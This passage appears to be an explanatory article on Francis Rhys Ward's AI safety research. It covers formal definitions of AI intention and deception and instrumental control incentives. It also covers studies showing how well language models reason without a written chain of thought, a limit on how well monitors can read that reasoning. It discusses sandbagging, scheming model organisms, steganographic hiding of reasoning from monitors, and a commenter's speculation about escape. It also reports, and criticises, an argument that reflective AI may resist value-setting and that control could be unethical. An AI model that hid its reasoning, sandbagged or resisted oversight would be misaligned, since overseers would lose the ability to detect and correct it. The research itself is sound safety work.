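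Strictly, the authors should have checked every combination of outcomes that included getting the coin, which they say is infeasible. But the example shows why it is useful to test the trained agent itself. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead applies Ward's definition to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. That may help in deciding whom to blame, but it would wrongly imply that the first CoinRun agent intended to get the coin, because its designers wanted it to.

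The other demonstrations used OpenAI's GPT-4, which has long been superseded, so they are now of interest mainly for their method. In one, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and his co-authors take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

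In a second test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked for breakfast ideas, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It wrote that it needed "monkey" first, steered the user towards that word, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it.

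The banana test is more convincing than the aspirin test because the apple serves as a control, showing that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to any mention of fruit. The aspirin test has no comparable control. Both tests are illustrations based on single conversations, with no count of how often the behaviour occurred.

Ward and his co-authors acknowledge a deeper difficulty. The definition depends on whether an agent changes its *policy*, but the same policy can produce different answers to different prompts. For example, someone who carries an umbrella only when rain is forecast is following the same policy when they leave it at home after a dry forecast. For the demonstrations, the researchers assume that a change in the meaning of the answer counts as a change of policy.

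The test gives a doubtful result in their last example. A user asked GPT-4 to translate dangerous instructions from French, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to do what the instructions described, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user dangerous knowledge, because it stopped translating once the user was sure to have that knowledge anyway.

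Ward and colleagues offer two readings. The first is that the verdict is wrong, because GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user's extra sentence named the subject, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. The second is that GPT-4 understood the text all along, and the extra sentence shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and harmless. In that case, they suggest, it may have intended to instruct the user.

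The test also fails on the second reading. If the extra sentence changed GPT-4's goals, the user's existing knowledge wasn't why GPT-4 refused, and the refusal isn't evidence of what it intended before. On either reading, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A better experiment would add a prompt in which the user names the subject without claiming to know it already. If the model refused that prompt too, the user's knowledge probably wouldn't explain the original refusal.

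### Instrumental control incentives

The path test for intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues introduced to formalise instrumental goals. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) contains an earlier version of the concept. Carey, Langlois and colleagues were dissatisfied with a still older notion, under which a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once even if it has no way to do so. Their version requires that controlling the variable be useful to the agent and that the agent be able to control it.

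In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects only a particular variable, and the other affects everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if it matters to the agent what the first copy does.

Unlike intention, which concerns the policy an agent actually follows, the incentive concerns the decision problem. In the recommender example, every optimal policy earns 1, but the system would earn 0.5 if viewers watched only what they would have watched under constant comedy. The system therefore has an incentive to control watching, whichever alternative policies we consider, even though it intends nothing when the only alternative is the helpful policy. This too is a calculation from the definitions. An expanded version of the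 2020 paper, retitled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, says that the incentive is closely related to Ward's notion of intent and has the same graphical test.

Designers can use the shared test to check a training method before there is any agent to observe. *MONA* (2025) applies it to a method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, but MONA limits the incentive to the current step, so the agent has no reason to set up a trick that would raise its reward later. Ward's theorem implies that the agent can't intend those later states either, provided its model of the world matches the diagram.

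Carey and colleagues warn, however, that ruling out an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a system with no incentive to change a user's opinions may still have an incentive to change something correlated with them.

### Agents that choose their own goals

All these definitions take the agent's utility function as given. Ward questioned this in a January 2025 forum post, *Why care about AI personhood?*, which lists the causal incentives literature among the work that treats AI systems as rational agents pursuing goals. He thought this view was incomplete, though he didn't call it wrong.

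The post accompanied the paper *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, in which Ward proposed three necessary conditions for an AI system to be a person: agency, theory of mind (an understanding of what others think) and self-awareness. He found the evidence on whether current systems meet them "surprisingly inconclusive".

The usual argument for AI risk is that people will build powerful agents, fail to give them the right goals, and lose control of them. The usual remedy is to work out how to specify and instil the right goals. Ward asked what happens if the agents are persons who reflect on their goals and decide for themselves what those goals should be.

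He argued that setting an AI system's goals then becomes less feasible, because a reflective agent may resist having its values chosen for it. It may also be less desirable, because such beings might be wiser and friendlier than the single-minded maximiser usually imagined, and we might do better to trust them. It also becomes less ethical, because controlling a person's mind is closer to slavery than to engineering. He also worried that unjust treatment would give AI systems a reason to rebel.

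The first commenter gave the best reply. They agreed with nearly everything Ward wrote about moral status, but strongly disagreed with the implied conclusion that perhaps we shouldn't try to solve alignment by technical means. They thought AI systems trained on human language might well pick up human values, but that these could be Genghis Khan's rather than Gandhi's. In their view, we shouldn't gamble the future on AI systems picking up the right ones.

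This objection seems right. Reflection has to start from values the agent already has, and a cruel agent that reflects may only become more consistent in its cruelty. Ward offered his optimism as a possibility and gave little argument for it. His ethical point still holds, however, since control can wrong the agent being controlled even when it is necessary. Another commenter thought that filtering training data seemed more or less fine, but that censoring a model's chain of thought, or even reading it, seemed unethical. A ban on reading it would remove one of the few ways people can spot a bad plan before the model acts on it.

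## Mentoring, later posts and the measurement of language models

Ward's doctoral papers ask what it would mean for an AI system to deceive someone or to intend something. Since then he has spent more of his time on tests of what language models can do. Besides the Center on Long-Term Risk and the York centre where he worked before his PhD, MATS lists four former employers:

- Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they are untrustworthy
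- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer kinds of AI
- the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government
- GovAI, which researches AI policy

The list has no dates or job titles, so it is unclear in what order he held these posts or whether any overlapped with his doctorate.

Ward is now research director of Arrow, but his profile doesn't give its founding date, funders, staff or research agenda. His description of the work that most excites him is the best clue to what Arrow will do. He names alignment science, especially "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. He also names technical work for governance that reduces public uncertainty about important questions.

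### Mentoring at MATS

In the winter 2024 cohort of MATS, Ward mentored fellows working on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, compares ways of getting a model to show abilities it is hiding.

According to the page for his 2026 MATS stream, Ward by default expected fellows to take on "reasonably conceptually-simple empirical projects". His doctoral papers, by contrast, are mostly definitions and theorems. By then, his typical project tested what a model can do, or what it tends to do without instructions on how to behave.

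He suggested that fellows could train model organisms of scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, or study whether training a model's character changes how often it games its reward. They could also write reports on what is publicly known about how AI companies monitor their models or how long their training episodes are. He was also open to projects measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and to conceptual work such as criticising the field's accounts of how AI could cause a disaster.

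Fellows would work in London and meet him one-to-one for one or two hours a week. He wanted people with technical skills who had built evaluations with Inspect, a framework for testing models, or who had worked on agents or fine-tuned models. He also preferred them to have finished at least one AI safety project.

### Reasoning without writing it down

Developers often monitor a language model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works only if the model needs to write its reasoning down. In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues measured how hard a problem models can solve when they have to answer immediately. The paper has 21 authors, including five MATS fellows and Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier research it extends. Gould is a fellow at Redwood with a doctorate in mathematical physics.

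They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The subjects include mathematics, coding, puzzles, cause and effect, and working out what other people believe. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing out their reasoning before answering. The main trend uses only benchmarks with very short answers, about three-quarters of the total, because a model can include its reasoning in a long answer, for example as comments in code.

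To compare models with people, the team needed to know how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the team ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it to estimate the missing ones.

They also measured difficulty without relying on how long people take. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model that reasons in writing, tried each question eight times. The team used the length of its shortest successful reasoning, in tokens (words or pieces of words), as the measure of difficulty. They dropped any question that o3-mini never got right, which they say had little effect because models without written reasoning rarely solve those questions either.

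The next step comes from the evaluation group METR, which introduced it in early 2025 to measure how long a task AI agents can complete, as METR (2026) recounts. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, if h is 3 minutes and k is 0.5, the model gets two-thirds of 45-second tasks right, half of 3-minute tasks and a third of 12-minute tasks.

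Without chain of thought, GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about 3 minutes. Across frontier models, this horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691). Measured in o3-mini reasoning tokens instead of time, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500, and the frontier doubling time is 437 days (341 to 571). The second interval is narrower partly because the team didn't model uncertainty in the token counts.

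If the trend continues, the time horizon will be about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even at the slow end of the 95% interval, it would be almost 10 minutes by 2030.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, their summary of the paper, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues compare this trend with METR's. When models may reason in writing, their time horizon on software tasks doubles every 182 days, about twice as fast as when they may not. The two trends were similar until GPT-4. Since then, most of the progress has come from written reasoning, which a monitor can read.

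They think three minutes of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little to work out a long-term plan to gain power or to decide to collude with other copies of the model. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more. They therefore want AI companies to track this number for their own models, which would take little computing power.

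### How far to trust the trend

The weakest part of the study is the human times. Claude's estimates could be systematically wrong, and its errors might differ between short and long tasks, which would distort the trend. When the team used only questions with measured times, the doubling time was 349 days, close to the original figure, but the 95% interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days. At the slowest rate in that interval, models would progress from GPT-5.5's three minutes to only about five minutes by 2030.

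The time a task takes a human may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. One reader of the study pointed out that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks of under a minute and on tasks of about an hour, but badly on five-minute tasks. Another found that the short-answer tasks longer than half an hour came almost entirely from one kind of test, spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's work. The authors replied that their full set has many more long tasks, and that including them, or leaving out any one benchmark, makes little difference to the trend.

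That reply is fairly convincing about the trend so far, but less so about the forecast of 25 minutes, because the main set has too few tasks of around that length to show whether a model has reached it.

The results may also partly reflect memorisation, since a model that remembers an answer doesn't have to reason. Ward and colleagues accept that some questions test factual recall, and say the headline number is a good but imperfect measure of reasoning. When they split the questions by subject, the doubling times ranged only from 246 to 387 days. Recall in one subject therefore can't explain the whole trend, although newer models could be remembering more in every subject.

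Other factors would make the estimates too low. Many recent models learned to solve problems by writing first, so a ban on writing is unfamiliar to them, and better prompts might raise their scores. A model that was sandbagging would also score below its real ability. And a model might hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text (*steganography*), which would let it do more than it can without writing while still evading a monitor. For these reasons, Ward and colleagues call their measurement a lower bound.

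This measurement is a lower bound on what models *could* do unseen. Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models hide their reasoning, and they note that some write it out even when they don't need to. Researchers would need a different test, closer to Ward's earlier work on intention, to find out whether a model conceals a plan and whether it does so to mislead anyone.

### GPT-6 Astra overtakes the forecast

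GPT-6 Astra exceeded the forecast of 7 minutes by 2028 about three months after the forecast was made. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, as Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), and the *Think Fast* team ran it on most of their benchmarks four days later. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), they put its time horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

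The range is so wide because the benchmarks were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Astra reliably failed so few tasks that the logistic curve was nearly flat and gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours on the short-answer tasks, which the team thought was far too high. They added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question on them wrong. This reduced the time horizon to 19 minutes.

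A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail all those tasks, and wouldn't have been surprised by a 60% success rate on real tasks of two to four hours. The commenter preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined time horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. The team defended their assumption by noting that Astra still does badly on some much shorter puzzles, but agreed that the lack of long tasks is a big limitation.

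The commenter is right about the upper end of the range, which comes almost entirely from the team's assumption about imaginary benchmarks. With one imaginary benchmark of two-hour tasks instead of ten of various lengths, the 95% interval runs from 9 minutes to 219 hours. With twenty starting at two hours, it runs from 7 to 37 minutes. On the short-answer tasks, the lower end stays between about 6 and 14 minutes whatever the team assumed, even with no imaginary benchmarks. Including the tasks with longer answers raises the lower end, so Astra had probably passed the 2028 forecast already.

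The raw scores don't depend on any of this, and they show a large jump on some tasks:

| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Tracking who holds a false belief | 59% | 99% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

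Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The comparison may slightly favor Astra, because the team gave only Astra a new prompt that helped it answer immediately. They doubt this harms the analysis.

Astra's performance varies widely between benchmarks, which a single time horizon does not show. On the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable separate estimate, its time horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for one of the sabotage-spotting tests. The post gives the median as around 2 to 3 minutes, though the median of the estimates it lists is about 4 minutes. Both figures exclude the benchmarks that were too easy for Astra to produce a usable estimate, so they understate the model's overall ability.

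Astra's time horizon drops from 19 minutes at a 50% success rate to 1.5 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure depends much less on the imaginary benchmarks, and is 1 minute without them. It may also be more useful for safety, because a model planning something in secret might need to be right more than half the time.

Some quick experiments support the view that these figures are lower bounds. The team added meaningless counting ("1, 2, 3...") to the question, which gives the model more text to process before it answers but no useful information. With 500 numbers added, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. The counting made little difference on several other benchmarks, and the score fell on a test of strategic scheming.

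Another commenter thought Astra might already be impossible to monitor in the ways that matter, because even in four minutes a person can consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking steps would help, and a model on a long task could have such thoughts repeatedly. A second commenter replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to make real long-term plans or evade good monitors, provided the AI companies are moderately competent, but found the trend extremely concerning. Whether many short stretches of hidden reasoning add up to a plan depends on how well a model can carry the plan forward without writing it down, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

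AISI found a similar jump in its own tests. Astra could solve problems without written working that take a strong competition-mathematics student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model that AISI tested managed about 6 minutes. Astra's result on the *Think Fast* team's mathematics benchmark is about 24 minutes (95% interval 17 to 41), so the two groups roughly agree on mathematics. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

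### Why unwritten reasoning improves

OpenAI researchers have since studied how different parts of a model's development affect its ability to reason without writing out a chain of thought (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). They found that one of the main factors was *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is meant to lower perplexity. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

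The problem is hard to avoid because ordinary improvements in pretraining bring the ability to reason unseen, whether or not a developer wants it. Wang and colleagues also found that later training can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

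Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that Astra is a "looped transformer", a network that runs its data through the same layers several times. That would give it more computation steps for each word it produces, which would fit its large gains on tasks that need many steps in a row. If the reports are true, the *Think Fast* forecast may have failed because it extended a trend from models built differently. draganover wants every leading AI company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.
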